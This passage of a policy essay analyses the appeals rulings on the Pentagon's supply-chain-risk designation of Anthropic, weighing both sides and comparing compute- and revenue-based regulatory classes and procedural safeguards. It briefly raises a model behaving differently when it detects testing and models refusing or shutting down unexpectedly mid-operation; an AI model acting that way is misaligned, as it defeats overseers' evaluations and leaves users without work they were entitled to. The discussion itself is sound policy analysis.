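The government's best argument is that a military buyer has to know a tool will work when needed. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to a prohibition. If that is accurate, it would have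 been a serious problem for military planning, because soldiers cannot renegotiate a contract during a battle.

The buyer also cannot easily verify what it has bought. According to Lawfare, the government was concerned about undisclosed guardrails built into Anthropic's products. The department tests each new version before using it, but a model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a hidden restriction might appear only in use. Lin considered the department's testing adequate because the government had offered no evidence that it was inadequate. Her conclusion was fair on the evidence before her, but the general worry about testing is reasonable.

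Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government, makes a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic can accept most of this and still object to the label because, as Lin noted, the department was free to buy another company's model. Not buying from Anthropic would have removed most of the risk and done the company much less harm.

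The cost rule shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unreliable Claude would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken ban on Anthropic. A ban is then justified if the probability that Claude is unreliable exceeds 1%. But if refusing to buy Claude would already prevent 95% of the harm, the ban can prevent only the remaining 5%, and the threshold becomes

1 / (1 + 0.05 × 99) = 17%

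The government argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop Claude from reaching military systems through subcontractors. This is the best reason for doing more than refusing to buy Claude, but the department's memo did not mention it, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

Anthropic's other strong argument is that the evidence hardly distinguishes it from its competitors. Every developer trains its own models and could alter the next version. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

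The department's behaviour also fits poorly with a belief that Anthropic was dangerous. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April, government officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. These actions make more sense if the department considered Anthropic a useful but difficult supplier.

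The evidence supports only the claim that the Pentagon could not rely on Anthropic for two specific uses. That is a good reason to buy those services elsewhere, but a poor reason to treat the company as a possible saboteur. The D.C. Circuit could uphold the label only because it read § 4713 as requiring much less than possible sabotage.

### Classes based on size

Other laws don't depend on a developer's record or motives. Illinois's SB 315 identifies large AI developers by a revenue threshold of $500 million and requires annual audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act has a class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough that a failure could affect society widely. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

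A developer can estimate this number before training starts. A common approximation multiplies the number of a model's parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

The model is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would be above it, at 1.2 × 10^25.

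Classes based on measures such as revenue and training compute are stable and easy to apply. A company's revenue can cross a threshold from one year to the next, but nobody has to decide whether the company is trustworthy. Bad press or a dispute with a minister doesn't change how much computing power a model took to train.

These classes are stable, but they contain no information about conduct, so a careful developer and a reckless one with the same revenue get the same treatment. A small company can also build a dangerous product without reaching the threshold, especially as training becomes more efficient. The EU partly allows for this by letting the European Commission add models below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many people use them.

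These classes are still useful for deciding which developers must meet safety requirements. Developers in the EU's class must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Including a large developer that turns out to be safe mainly adds the cost of audits and paperwork. The audits also produce evidence that membership in the class does not provide. Trucking scores are similarly used only to decide where to direct inspections. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic based on little evidence, without an intermediate step like these, so a mistake was far more expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

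### Questions for any label with legal force

Both rulings are about military procurement, but the problems they deal with would arise for any regulator that wanted to label an AI developer unsafe.

Whether the designation held up under each law depended largely on how the law defined the risk, since one says "subvert" and the other says "manipulate". A definition should be narrow enough to exclude some companies. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by warning that it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If so, the label covers ordinary commercial behaviour.

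The assessor should settle the definition before looking for evidence. Hegseth announced the designation on Friday 27 February, and the memo justifying it is dated the following Monday. Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memo, although the department's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. An assessor in a dispute with a company is badly placed to judge whether it can be trusted.

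Anthropic learned the factual basis for the § 3252 designation only after it had sued. Judge Lin held that the company should have been able to respond beforehand, because it could easily have corrected the department's belief that it had remote control over deployed models. The clearest practical benefit of a right to reply is that a company can correct a false alarm before the label does any damage.

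The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of earlier process as a matter of urgency, since war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It added that Anthropic later got to respond and that its answers had not changed the department's findings. An emergency can justify acting before hearing from the company, but Hegseth had also told Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months, which makes it harder to believe there was no time for a written reply.

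Hegseth's order covered all business between military contractors and Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no law authorised this. The designation still in force applies only to work for the Defense Department and leaves other agencies free to use Claude.

The rulings in the two cases did not change Claude itself, but contractors could easily misjudge the label's reach while the cases were running. After the August ruling, a law firm wrote on Mondaq that contractors no longer had to cut ties with Anthropic, although the designation under § 4713 was still in force. After the September ruling, commentary in National Law Review advised them to treat that designation as an active requirement.

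Section 3252 also requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth stated in his letters that no milder measure was reasonably available, but he did not discuss any. A regulator who has to explain in writing why milder measures would not work is more likely to notice when refusing to buy would be enough.

Hegseth's letter made the § 3252 designation immediate and permanent, with no date for reassessment. A permanent label suits AI poorly because a developer may replace a model within weeks, and the label would still apply to versions that did not exist when the department made its decision. An expiry date would force the department to check whether its reasons still held.

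Anthropic could appeal to the department within 30 days of the § 3252 letter. Under § 4713, a company can ask the D.C. Circuit to review its exclusion within 60 days of the notice, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. These procedures let a company argue that the designation was wrong from the start, but they do not specify what a correctly designated company would have to change to have the designation removed.

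The EU's rules do better on this point. A developer whose model crosses the computing threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and a developer whose model the Commission has classified as posing such risk can request a new assessment after six months. In Anthropic's case, the government said it feared that the company would secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the department's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the designation.
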